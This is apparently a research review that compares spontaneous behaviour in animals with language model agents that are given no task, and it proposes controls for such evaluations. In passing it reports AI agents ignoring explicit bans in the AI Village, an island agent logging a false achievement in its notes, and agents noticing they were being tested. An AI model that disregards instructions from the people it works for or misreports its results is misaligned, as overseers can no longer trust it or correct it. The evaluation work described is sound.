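Experiments on mice haven't settled the question either. In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, activity across the cortex predicted a movement about three to seven seconds ahead. The mice may have committed to moving that early, but the prediction would also beat chance if the movement had only become more likely by then. This happens in Schurger's model, where a mouse whose x is already high will probably move soon.

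*Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* suggests something between the two positions. Mice had to wait at least 3.3 seconds after a cue before licking for juice, and slow changes in dopamine activity altered their chance of licking at any given moment. In *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing*, experimenters disturbed the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, while mice were timing their licks. They concluded that the two areas together produce a rising signal that acts as an adjustable timer. This is good evidence that something accumulates, though a timer needs steady input more than noise. In both tasks, a cue started the wait and the mice had learned how long it should last, so the results may not apply to actions without a cue.

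An evaluator could investigate the same question much more directly in a language model agent. Suppose an agent writes 200 tokens of reasoning and then deletes a file. The evaluator could go back to several points in that text and sample a hundred continuations from each. If 95 of the continuations from the tenth token end in deletion, the outcome was nearly settled by then. If only 5 end in deletion at every point before the last few tokens, a token sampled near the end made the difference. The evaluator should sample at the same temperature as the original run, because a lower one would usually make the outcome look settled earlier.

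### What wakes an agent

Re-running the text shows when a model became likely to act, but not why it was running. The scaffold always starts the model, through either its loop or a heartbeat. This leaves open whether the agent does anything once it is running, and what it does.

An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, can be triggered in several ways. On the discussion site Moltbook, its heartbeat wakes it at intervals of four hours or more. The agent reads what is new, posts or comments if the model outputs an instruction to do so, and goes dormant again. A separate mechanism wakes it immediately when another user mentions it, and its owner can prompt it at any time. The site also supplies an instruction file that suggests topics, such as something the agent helped its owner with that day.

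A log of the trigger before each call would show what activated the agent. Outsiders who see only the published posts have to infer the trigger.

### What the timing of posts on Moltbook shows

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a site on which only AI agents could post. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion and declared hostility to humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out how much of this came from the agents themselves. The data covered 55,932 agents and 226,938 posts over fourteen days.

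Li reasoned that an agent on a heartbeat should post at regular intervals, whereas a person prompts an agent at irregular times. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean. An account with intervals of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours has a coefficient of about 0.02. One with intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 13 and 2 hours also averages four hours, but its coefficient is about 1.3.

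Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts needed for the calculation. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as mixed. Li also traced six themes that had attracted attention, including the religion and the claims of consciousness, and found that none had first appeared on a clearly autonomous account.

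In Li's study, regular timing is the sign of autonomy, whereas in flies irregular timing suggested an internal origin. A Poisson process, the model of simple noise in the fly experiments, has a coefficient of variation of exactly 1. The flies in the white arena produced more long intervals than such a process would, so Li's rule would probably have classed them as human-influenced. Both inferences can be reasonable because the agents had a timer that ran outside the model, while nobody had given the flies one. "Autonomous" in Li's study can therefore mean only that no person prompted the post, not that the model started it.

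The measure also penalises agents that make choices. Suppose that an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. The number of wakings from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, which gives a coefficient of

√(1 − p)

An agent that posts half the times it wakes would have a coefficient of about 0.71 and count as mixed. To fall below 0.5, it would have to post more than three quarters of the times it wakes, so the accounts that look most autonomous on this measure are those that post almost every time the timer goes off.

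### The shutdown as a check

Li did not know for certain how any of the accounts were operated, so the method had to be tested another way. The wording of the posts and the account owners' profiles did not help, because neither was related to the timing categories. The main check used a security breach that took the site offline, for 44 hours according to Li. Afterwards the agents' old access keys no longer worked, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

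In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to confirm that people were behind the irregular accounts, since people who were actively using their agents would reconnect them sooner. This explanation is plausible, but it contradicts another that Li gives elsewhere, which is that a high share of accounts were regular after the restart because heartbeat agents needed no reconnection and resumed first.

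The dates are also inconsistent. Li puts the shutdown at 17:35 on 31 January and the restart at 13:25 on 3 February, about 68 hours later. A restart at the same time on 2 February would make the gap almost exactly 44 hours, and some comments in the data are dated 2 February, so 3 February is probably wrong. The rule for sorting posts into those before and after the restart also uses 3 February. If the analysis used that date, the "first six hours" may have begun a day late.

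A more serious problem is that the shutdown may have distorted the measure it was supposed to test. An account that posted every four hours before and after the shutdown would have one interval of about 48 hours. With that gap and 19 ordinary intervals, its coefficient would be above 1.5. Even if it posted on schedule for the rest of the fourteen days, its coefficient would be slightly above 1. Li describes removing intervals shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing this gap. If the gap stayed in, the agents that kept most closely to their heartbeat schedule were counted as human-influenced.

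The accounts classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but a minimum of four hours between wakings allows only six wakings a day. An agent could post several times per waking, but its intervals would then alternate between short and long, and its posting would no longer look regular. Many of these accounts may have run on some other timer, such as a simple posting script. Elsewhere in the study, Li treats mechanical timing as a sign of human control. In that case, four accounts produced about a third of the comments collected in the early period and often commented on the same post within seconds of each other.

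The method also leaves out the 82% of accounts with fewer than five posts. Li's percentages are therefore rough estimates at best. The broader conclusion that people were behind much of the striking activity has other support, because the site's exposed database let anyone post directly as any agent.

One of Li's six themes has a clearer explanation that does not depend on timing. Posts in which agents wrote about "my human" made up 17.2% of content before the shutdown. The phrase appears in the instructions that the site gave to agents, so they probably picked it up there.

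### A self-learning test for agents

The fly experiment could be adapted to language model agents by giving an agent two tools that return the same documents and letting it use either one. Every result would also show a balance, which would normally fall by one unit per call. During training, each call to one of the tools would reduce the balance by five units, without any announcement of the change. The nine periods would remain, but each would last 120 calls instead of 120 seconds.

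In the first test after the last training period, every call uses one unit again. An agent that makes 90 of its 120 calls with the tool that never used extra units scores 0.5, like the fly that spent 90 seconds on the safe side. During training, one tool should use extra units for half of the copies, and the other tool should for the rest. This is because models often strongly favour one tool, and an agent that preferred the tool without extra units from the start could score 0.5 without learning anything.

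The yoked copy receives the same extra charges at the same steps, whichever tool it uses. If its choices change as much as the first agent's, the cause is the falling balance rather than the link between the balance and the agent's own calls. Identical copies of a model do not differ in sensitivity as two flies might, but they can still respond to chance patterns. If a yoked copy uses both tools equally and receives eight extra charges, there is a 7% chance that at least seven of them will follow calls to the same tool. The copy may then avoid that tool even though using it did not cause the charges. Each agent should therefore have several yoked copies.

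How the agent learns about the cost can change what the test measures. A heated fly can sense that something is wrong, but it has to discover that its own turning is responsible. An error message such as "this tool is expensive, use the other one" states the connection, so an agent that obeys it is responding to a stimulus. The agent can also reread the message during the test, whereas the fly is tested with the heat off. Even "cost: 5" printed beside a tool's name works like a label. If the agent sees only its balance, in the same format after every call, it has to work out more from its own record.

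This improves the test but does not make it equivalent to the one for flies. A trained fly carries the change in its nervous system, whereas an agent with fixed weights has only the text in its context, so erasing the record of training would also erase the learning. The record must also fit in a context of 65,536 tokens. The nine periods contain 1,080 calls in total, which leaves about 60 tokens per call, and a longer record would push the training out of the context before the test.

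It is also unclear why an agent would try to keep its balance from falling, whereas flies avoid heat without being told to. If the instructions say to save units, the evaluator has supplied the goal, and success shows only that the agent can find out which of its actions waste them. If the instructions don't mention the balance, an agent that ignores it may not have noticed the pattern or may have no reason to act on it. Running both versions would help, because an agent that succeeds only with the instruction would show that it can tell which actions waste units but does not avoid them unprompted.

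### Lever pressing in CheeseBench

Researchers have already tested language models on a simpler task with rewards. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine laboratory tests for rodents into small maps drawn with text characters. One is an operant chamber, the box with levers that Skinner used for rats. The model moves a figure around the map by stepping forward, turning or staying put, and earns a reward for pressing the correct one of two levers.

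Qwen2.5-VL-32B succeeded on 100% of trials and Qwen2.5-VL-72B on 98%. The reference figure for mice, 90%, is Bugaud's estimate from published learning curves rather than a result from the same task. A simple learning program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation also reached 98%. Success in the chamber therefore requires only associating actions with rewards.

Newer and more capable models did not do better on every task. In the shuttle box, a signal warns of a penalty, and the figure has to move to the other compartment in time. The table-based program succeeded on 100% of trials and Qwen2.5-VL-32B on 95%. Claude Haiku 4.5 managed 60%, and most of the other commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, scored between 10% and 40%. Bugaud suggests that these models may be more cautious about acting early when rewards are uncertain. Most of them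 had only ten trials in each version of the map, so the individual percentages are imprecise.

The lever task is not a test of self-learning. The prompt sets maximising reward as the model's only goal and includes advice to repeat what brings a reward and change what brings a penalty. The levers are also visible on the map, so a model can learn that a certain place brings a reward without learning anything about its own movements.

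The results also depend heavily on the scaffold. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average success across the nine tasks ranged from 20% to 57%, depending on settings such as how many actions the model chose at once and how many past steps it could see. It did best when it saw only one past step and its own short notes. These figures are rough because each task had only 15 trials.

Bugaud did not include a yoked copy or a period without rewards in the lever task. An evaluator could add both by replaying one run's rewards to a second copy and then letting both copies continue without rewards.

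## What do language model agents do when given no task?

Maye and colleagues observed what flies do spontaneously by hanging them in a white cylinder where nothing changed. The closest equivalent for a language model agent is a scaffold that keeps calling the model without giving it a task. The agent still receives a stimulus, the prompt, which can suggest what to do, so the prompt's exact wording matters as much as the results.

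### Does the same model always do the same thing?

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested each of six models in three runs of ten cycles. During a cycle, the agent could read and write to a persistent memory and send messages to a human operator, who replied but did not usually start a conversation. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note, which the scaffold passed on to the next cycle.

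The system prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." It also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", added "you must proactively choose what to explore", and ended with "Enjoy!" So the agents had no assigned topic, but they had an instruction to be active, which the scaffold repeated at the start of every cycle.

Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

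| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one of the projects, o3 spent its ten cycles designing a search algorithm based on the scent trails of ants. It wrote a program to test the idea but couldn't run it, and found four bugs by working through the code step by step. In one of the self-experiments, Gemini predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by reading its memory. In a typical philosophical run, Claude Opus 4.1 went from the Ship of Theseus to theories of consciousness.

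Three models each showed a single pattern across all their runs. Randomly shuffling the 18 labels among the models would give three or more models a matching set only about 1% of the time. The models therefore probably did differ, provided that the runs were sorted fairly. Szeider doesn't describe a second rater or any attempt to hide which model produced which run.

The agents ran at temperatures between 0 and 0.2, which could have made repeated runs artificially alike. But Grok 4 ran at a temperature of zero and still showed all three patterns. Rounding differences on the server or the operator's replies may have made its runs diverge. The replies did influence other runs. When a Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate, and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic. Claude Sonnet 4 sent the operator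 8.3 messages per run on average and o3 only 0.7, so the operator's replies can explain little of o3's consistency.

Szeider also had each model continue all 18 histories after the tenth cycle and rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (like a mature human's). Across these histories, GPT-5's ratings averaged 1.6 and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 6.9. The history also affected the ratings, since o3 gave 1.0 when continuing its own runs and 5.3 when continuing Sonnet's. These ratings are not evidence about whether a model experiences anything, but they again show that both the weights and the text affect what an agent writes.

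### The same models in other settings

Four of the six models also took part in the AI Village, a project in which agents with their own computers work alongside each other on the internet. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes a week in October 2025 when the staff set no common goal. The week opened with the message, "I encourage you to each choose your own goal to pursue!" The message also suggested that the agents not all pick the same one, asked them to state their goals every day, and ruled out creating documents or spreadsheets and reporting supposed bugs. The account is a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the participants, and may contain errors.

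GPT-5 archived AI research papers, and o3 tried to build a bot to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day. Both choices match the projects these models took up in Szeider's runs. Claude Opus 4.1 chose quite different subjects from before, comparing online learning platforms and building a timeline of the history of AI. It now had a computer and the internet, whereas in Szeider's runs it had little to work with except its memory and an operator, which may have made its own nature an obvious subject. A tendency that looks like a fixed trait of a model may therefore hold only in one kind of setting.

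Some agents seem to have ignored the two bans. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote an AI ethics framework, and on the last day Gemini 2.5 Pro examined four collaboration tools and reported critical bugs in all of them. Behaviour that continues despite an instruction not to do it is better evidence of a tendency than behaviour that follows an instruction, but it doesn't show that the tendency lies in the weights. According to the opening message, agents had been doing both things a lot lately, and they may have carried the habit over in their notes.

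Models also differ when they talk to copies of themselves. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models discuss topics such as school uniforms, usually for 20 turns. The models did have a task, since the system prompt placed them in "a vibrant online discussion forum" and asked for "well-reasoned opinions". In most runs, one model argued for the proposal and the other against it.

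To compare the endings, Ko and Geiping turned each model's final messages into lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts, and subtracted the average for each topic. They then calculated a separation score for each model A and its nearest rival B:

S = d² / W_A

Here W_A is the average squared distance of A's messages from their own centre, and d² is the average squared distance between A's messages and B's. They take a score above 1 as a sign that the models end in separate regions, and every model scored above 1. But the score can't be lower than 1, because

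d² = W_A + W_B + D²

where D is the distance between the two centres. Two identical models would score about 2.

The published figures still show that the average endings differ between models, even though the score does not show that they form separate regions. Grok 4.1 scored 1.55, with a W of 0.31, and the nearest other model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a W of 0.07, which makes D² about 0.10. If the two models had the same centre, chance would give a D² of only about 0.02 with 20 topics. The models also drifted apart when both had a neutral role, and selected conversations ended in similar places when repeated with three random seeds.

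How a conversation ends also depends on the partner. When two different models talked, GPT-4.1 nano moved on average about two thirds of the way from its usual ending towards its partner's, and Claude Haiku 4.5 about a quarter. Ko and Geiping also cite a finding by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to strings of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of what it just read, so a small bias grows with every turn. An agent that reads its own notes in every cycle could amplify its biases in the same way.

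### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed record of agents without a task. They connected Claude Code, a programming assistant running on Claude Opus 4.7, to a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received text descriptions of the island and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. Thirteen copies ran for thirty hours each. Every hour, the scaffold cleared the agent's context and reset the island but left its files in place.

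The system prompt began, "You are a being living in your world." A file called SOUL.md included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." and "You love exploring and learning new things." The first message of each session was "Begin", and whenever the agent ended its turn, the scaffold sent, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Cloos and colleagues describe this as a minimal instruction that mentions no specific activity, but it does describe the agent as one that loves exploring.

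The agents built towers, climbed hills, laid out constellations and invented versions of basketball and bowling. One spelled its name in cubes and later, after losing a ring in the sea, built a stone heart as a memorial to it. Some ran experiments. One agent noticed that blocks thrown during a jump flew unusually high, tested whether they would fly lower if it threw them while falling, and found that they did.

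The thirteen agents' histories diverged, although their weights, prompts and starting conditions were the same. Small differences from the sampler or the server must have started this, and the memory files then preserved and enlarged them. Agent 12, for example, recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and advised itself not to waste time trying. It never got onto a raised platform in thirty hours, although other agents did so repeatedly by jumping. Instead it drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. This drawing may not reflect a preference, because a false note had ruled out one of the alternatives.

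Cloos and colleagues argue that the activities meet four criteria for animal and human play: self-imposed rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals that the player readily changes. They had Claude Opus 5 score the transcripts blind to which model had produced them. Over ten hours, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about five times as many points on each criterion as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Each total is a sum over episodes, so the difference may partly reflect how much the agents did rather than how playful each episode was. Both models ran in the same scaffold with the same prompt, so the difference still suggests an effect of the model.

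GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 took up far fewer activities than Claude. Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the five Kimi agents reported making a pattern on the ground. This comparison is less well controlled because each model ran in its own company's programming assistant, with that assistant's default instructions.

### What the agents learned

After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the Claude agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with thirteen new copies whose memory files contained only the original templates. When asked to build as many five-block towers as possible, eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two, and two of the new ones did. The island starts with enough cubes for only two towers, but the experienced agents had learned that throwing the rock hard produces more cubes. The experienced agents also placed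 an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, the island's highest point, while the new agents placed 3.5. The two groups built single towers of similar height.

The weights were identical, so the experienced agents' advantage had to come from their files. To confirm this, the researchers deleted specific notes from three agents' files. Without its notes on the rock, agent 2 built two towers on average instead of six, while its other scores stayed the same. Without its notes on throwing during a jump, agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the Spire. Agent 7 had wrongly recorded that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers without that note. The researchers repeated each test five times, but they chose only three agents, so the size of these effects may not be typical.

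Cloos and colleagues take the learning as evidence that the agents weren't simply replaying examples memorised in training, since the island was new to them. This is convincing for the techniques but less so for the choice of activities, because bowling, constellations and spelling one's name are familiar from human writing. The deletions show how the agents' notes contributed to later performance, but not why an agent without a task threw the rock.

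### Taking the curiosity out of the prompt

The best evidence on that question comes from five further runs with Claude Opus 4.7. Cloos and colleagues removed SOUL.md and cut the added system prompt to the location of the workspace, a statement that it persists across sessions, and the command for fetching the island's instructions. The remaining prompt did not name the agents, describe them as living beings or mention curiosity. The researchers saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

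This makes it unlikely that the curious persona alone produced the variety. However, the evidence is limited because it comes from five runs and the researchers report no statistical test. They also compared the range of activities recorded in the agents' memory files, so an agent that built one tower in thirty hours would count the same as one that built towers all day.

An agent's records can also be wrong. In the main experiment, agent 10 recorded that it had juggled two blocks for ten cycles without a drop, and built a monument to the feat. It then tried fifty cycles and finished in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come back down. Its program had been grabbing the blocks again before they could fly away. The agent noticed this and cancelled the record, but similar errors could remain in the files.

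The five runs still involved some prompting. All other settings stayed the same, so the agents presumably still received the message with the request not to stop. They also still had the memory templates, which had space for techniques, mistakes and hypotheses, and instructions to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. These instructions give an agent a reason to run experiments even if nobody has described it as curious. Cloos and colleagues write that they did not prompt the agents to create tasks, experiment or play. That is true of direct instructions, but the templates come close to suggesting experiments.

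*TerraLingua* (2026) tested the effect of motivational wording more directly. Twenty agents running on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lived on a grid, where they had to find food, could reproduce, and could leave written objects for others to read. Each agent lived for at most 100 time steps. The researchers added one of three endings to an otherwise identical prompt and ran each version five times:

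| Ending of the prompt | Written objects per agent | Survival of the population, in time steps |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the rules of the world | 2.33 | 1,590 |
| "You have no set goal and are free to choose your own goals" | 5.31 | 1,671 |
| "You are driven by a desire to create and innovate" | 9.62 | 108 |

The agents with the creative ending wrote about four times as much as those with no ending. They also neglected food and hardly reproduced, so their populations died out around when the first generation reached its maximum age. The middle version lists possible goals, including exploring, cooperating and fighting, although it sounds neutral. Agents given this version produced more than twice as many written objects as those given the rules alone.

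Even when given only the rules, the agents had reasons to act. The prompt described each agent as "an autonomous living being" that would die if its energy ran out. It also listed the agent's personality traits, including the strength of its drive to reproduce.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about how much the prompt matters. Removing the persona on the island left the range of activities much the same, while changing the ending in *TerraLingua* changed how much the agents produced. A prompt could strongly affect how often an agent does something without affecting which things it does at least once in thirty hours. The studies also used different models.

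### Was doing nothing a real option?

None of these agents could stop acting as easily as a fly in a white arena can stop turning. When the fly stops, the experimenter records that it stopped.

| Study | Words that invited activity | What happened if an agent did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Szeider | "you must proactively choose what to explore" | The next cycle began with the same prompt |
| Cloos and colleagues | "You love exploring and learning new things" | The scaffold asked it not to stop |
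| *TerraLingua*, middle version | "free to choose your own goals" | It lost energy and eventually starved |
| AI Digest | "choose your own goal to pursue" | Staff told it to stop waiting around |
| Ko and Geiping | "contribute thoughtful, insightful, and well-reasoned opinions" | The conversation continued for the set number of turns |

Repeated prompting can make even a weak tendency look strong. Suppose that an agent has a 5% chance of starting some activity each time the scaffold calls it. After 100 calls, the chance that it has started something at least once is

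1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

Once an agent has started doing something, its context contains a half-finished activity, which makes further activity more likely. A heartbeat that wakes an agent on Moltbook several times a day has the same effect.

The island study contains good evidence that the agents would often have stopped if left alone. Cloos and colleagues report that the model frequently ended its turn as if it had finished. In longer sessions, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into loops of idling, so the researchers began clearing the context every hour. This was reasonable for a study of play, but it means the study cannot show how active the agents are when left alone, just as a biologist could not measure an animal's undisturbed activity while rousing it whenever it settled down.

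The agents still idled at times despite these measures. After building a spiral galaxy out of blocks, agent 9 wrote, "Resting on the edge of my galaxy," and then answered each of several requests to continue with a single full stop. Cloos and colleagues labelled such periods "resting" because the agents often described them as a deliberate break, but the full stop may also be the shortest possible reply to a message that demands one. The system prompt had told the agents to avoid "an endless response loop", so these episodes are some of the better evidence of a tendency that the prompt did not encourage. The published timelines understate them because the model that labelled the transcripts had to merge any pause of less than five minutes into the activity next to it.

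Training is another source of activity, because a model tuned to follow instructions may treat even "Begin" as a request for work. Szeider attributes the three patterns mainly to training on human text and says that they are not evidence of self-awareness. This explanation fits the results, but the tendencies are still real and useful to evaluators. For example, GPT-5 started a project all three times, which is some evidence of how it will behave when its instructions run out.

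These studies support the claim that models differ in what they tend to do when they have few instructions, and that some of these differences persist across repeated runs. They do not show that the agents became active without being asked to.

### Better controls

None of these studies combined a neutral prompt, an easy way to do nothing, and several wordings of the prompt. The following controls are proposals.

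A more neutral prompt would list the available commands and what each one does, without calling the agent autonomous, curious or alive. The memory file would start empty, without headings for techniques or hypotheses. After every turn, the scaffold would send the same short line, such as "Next turn." Evaluators should also hide anything that reveals the experiment. In early island runs, before Cloos and colleagues isolated the agents, some agents worked out from the surrounding folders that they were experimental subjects and began writing notes about what was being tested.

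Doing nothing should take the agent no more effort than acting. The agent could have a "wait" command that is as short as the others and carries no penalty, and an "end" command that permanently closes the session. The scaffold should accept the agent's decision to end the session and record it as a result. The evaluator can then report how many calls passed before the first action and what share of runs ended without one. The order of the commands should change from run to run, because models often favour an option for its position in a list. Including a command that sounds active but changes nothing would also help. An agent that keeps using it as often as the working commands is probably responding to the commands' names rather than their effects.

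Several wordings are necessary because no single prompt is certain to be neutral. Suppose that a model starts a project in 50% of runs on average, but that this share varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With five wordings, the uncertainty in the average is at least

20 / √5 ≈ 9 percentage points

however many runs the evaluator adds for each wording. With twenty wordings it could fall to about 4.5 points. Ten runs of each of twenty wordings would therefore be more informative than a hundred runs of each of two, although they cost the same.

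Some versions of the prompt should discourage activity, for example by adding that no response is necessary. If a model still starts projects, the tendency is much harder to attribute to the prompt. If it stops when the prompt allows it to, its projects under the other versions were probably a response to the prompt.

No prompt can remove the effects of assistant training. Researchers could measure them by running the same test on a base model and on its tuned version. But a base model may not produce valid commands unless the prompt includes examples of them, and the examples would suggest what to do. The prompts for both models should therefore include the same examples, with the commands for waiting and ending the session appearing as often as the others.

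## Does spontaneous behaviour show that an agent has goals?

Spontaneous behaviour does not by itself show that an agent has goals, because one animal can perform an unprompted action for its outcome while another performs the same action regardless of its outcome. Suppose that a language model agent without a task starts compiling an index of its files in nearly every run, whatever the wording of the prompt. The activity would be spontaneous, but it would not yet show that the agent is trying to produce a finished index.

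Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained thirsty mice to press a lever for a flavoured nutritional drink, with no signal for when to press. One group trained for five days longer than the other, but the two groups pressed at similar rates on the training days they had in common. The researchers then let the mice drink their fill before a test. Mice with less training pressed less when they had just had the drink that the lever earned, while those with more training showed no reliable change.

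Watching an animal for longer doesn't help if its actions have no consequences. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for finding cheese, so nobody could tell a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering at random. The same problem applies to the fly in the white arena, because its turns had no effect.

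Biologists therefore manipulate the consequences, and they have a separate test for each half of the definition of goal-directed behaviour.

### Making the outcome worthless

Outcome devaluation tests whether the action depends on the outcome's current value. Manusky and colleagues did it in three steps.

First, the mice learned that pressing produced the drink, which was chocolate for some and vanilla for others. At the start, every press produced the drink. Later, a press produced it only after an unpredictable interval, which averaged 15 seconds for one day and 30 seconds after that. The briefly trained group had two days at 30 seconds, and the overtrained group had seven.

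Next, each mouse had 45 minutes of free access in its home cage to the flavour it had been working for, and on another day it had the same access to the other flavour. The mouse was full on both days, so fullness in general could not explain a difference between the two days.

Finally, the mouse went back to the lever for ten minutes, during which pressing earned nothing. Manusky and colleagues scored the two test days with an index:

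index = presses on the devalued day / (presses on the devalued day + presses on the other day)

For example, a mouse that pressed 15 times on the devalued day and 45 times on the other would score 0.25. A score of 0.5 means devaluation made no difference, and 0 means the mouse didn't press at all on the devalued day.

Among the 27 mice, the briefly trained ones pressed much less on the devalued day (p < 0.0001), while the overtrained ones did not (p = 0.63). The briefly trained mice also scored clearly lower on the index. In a separate check, eight other mice drank more of the second flavour after filling up on the first. This check matters because mice that couldn't taste the difference would have seemed to be pressing out of habit.

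Overtrained mice may still have had the goal. In a further experiment, Manusky and colleagues used a drug to silence neurons in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that habits depend on. Overtrained mice then pressed less on the day the reward was devalued, much as briefly trained mice did. They must still have known what the lever earned, so a failed devaluation test shows only what controls the action at that moment, not everything the animal knows or wants.

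### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Contingency degradation tests the other half of the definition, whether the action depends on causing the outcome. The strength of the link between an action and a reward is

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

If an animal gets a reward 60% of the time when it presses and never when it doesn't, ΔP is 0.6. If it gets the reward just as often without pressing, ΔP falls to zero. The reward is as good as before, but the animal no longer has to press to get it.

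Manusky and colleagues used a stricter version called omission, which makes ΔP negative. A drink arrived automatically every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the timer. A mouse that never pressed would get about 180 drinks in the hour, and one that pressed every 15 seconds would get none. Overtrained mice pressed more than briefly trained ones and so got fewer drinks. They also pressed more the next day, in a ten-minute test without rewards.

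The two tests can give different results for the same animal. Alcaraz, Fresno and colleagues (2018), in *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, trained rats on two actions that earned different foods. During training and testing, they silenced neurons that run from the prefrontal cortex to part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. These rats did not favour the action whose food they still valued, but they did favour the action that still produced its food. Each group had only six to eight rats, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, passing one test is not enough to show that behaviour is goal-directed.

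### Why the test gives no reward

The lever delivers nothing during a devaluation test. If it still delivered the chocolate drink, a mouse that was tired of chocolate could press it, taste the drink and learn on the spot to press less. To press less from the start, without any reward, the mouse has to combine two things it already knows, that the lever earns chocolate and that it has had enough chocolate. Mice eventually stop pressing an unrewarded lever anyway, so the researchers keep the test short and compare it with an equally unrewarded test on another day.

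Alcaraz and colleagues showed that testing without food can change the result. In another group of rats, they silenced neurons that run the opposite way, from the thalamus to the prefrontal cortex, again during both training and testing. After the initial training, they degraded the contingency for one action. While food was still arriving, the treated rats cut back on that action as much as untreated rats did. In a later test without food, only the untreated rats still avoided it.

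Experiments on people suggest that the degradation test may miss habits. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, ran three preregistered experiments in which people pressed keys for coins over three days. In the first experiment, 50 people had 24 two-minute training blocks with one symbol and six with another. During training, responding in a given second earned coins 60% of the time, and not responding never did. In the test blocks, responding still earned coins 60% of the time, but not responding earned them 90% of the time. Over two minutes, someone who always responded would win about 72 times, and someone who never responded would win about 108 times.

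If more training creates stronger habits, people should have found it harder to stop responding to the overtrained symbol. But the response rate fell by about the same amount for both symbols, from 0.90 to 0.38 responses per second for the overtrained one and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. The data were about seven times more likely if overtraining made no difference than if it had the predicted effect. The other two experiments found no effect of overtraining either.

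People may not have formed habits in three days, or this test may have been unable to detect them. The test blocks kept delivering coins, so someone who began by responding out of habit could notice the change within seconds and stop. Participants had also read in the instructions that coins could arrive without a response. Language model agents are probably more like these participants than like mice, because they too read instructions and can adjust within a few steps. Quick adjustment while rewards are still arriving is therefore weak evidence that an agent was originally acting for the reward.

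### How fully do models pursue a goal they are given?

Researchers have measured goal-directedness in language models, but mostly in a different sense. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully a model uses its capabilities towards a goal stated in the prompt. Their measure is

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

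E[R_π] is the model's average result, E[R_π₀] is the average result of acting at random, and max E[R_π*] is the best average result possible for an agent with the model's capabilities. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its capabilities allowed, even if it did the task badly, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%. To find out how well the model could do, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate a block's height. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by an agent that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In a hypothetical case where random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 17 and the model's 16.2, the model would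 score (16.2 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.6.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most did not use their capabilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, but seemed to fall slightly short when they had to measure blocks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then took only one.

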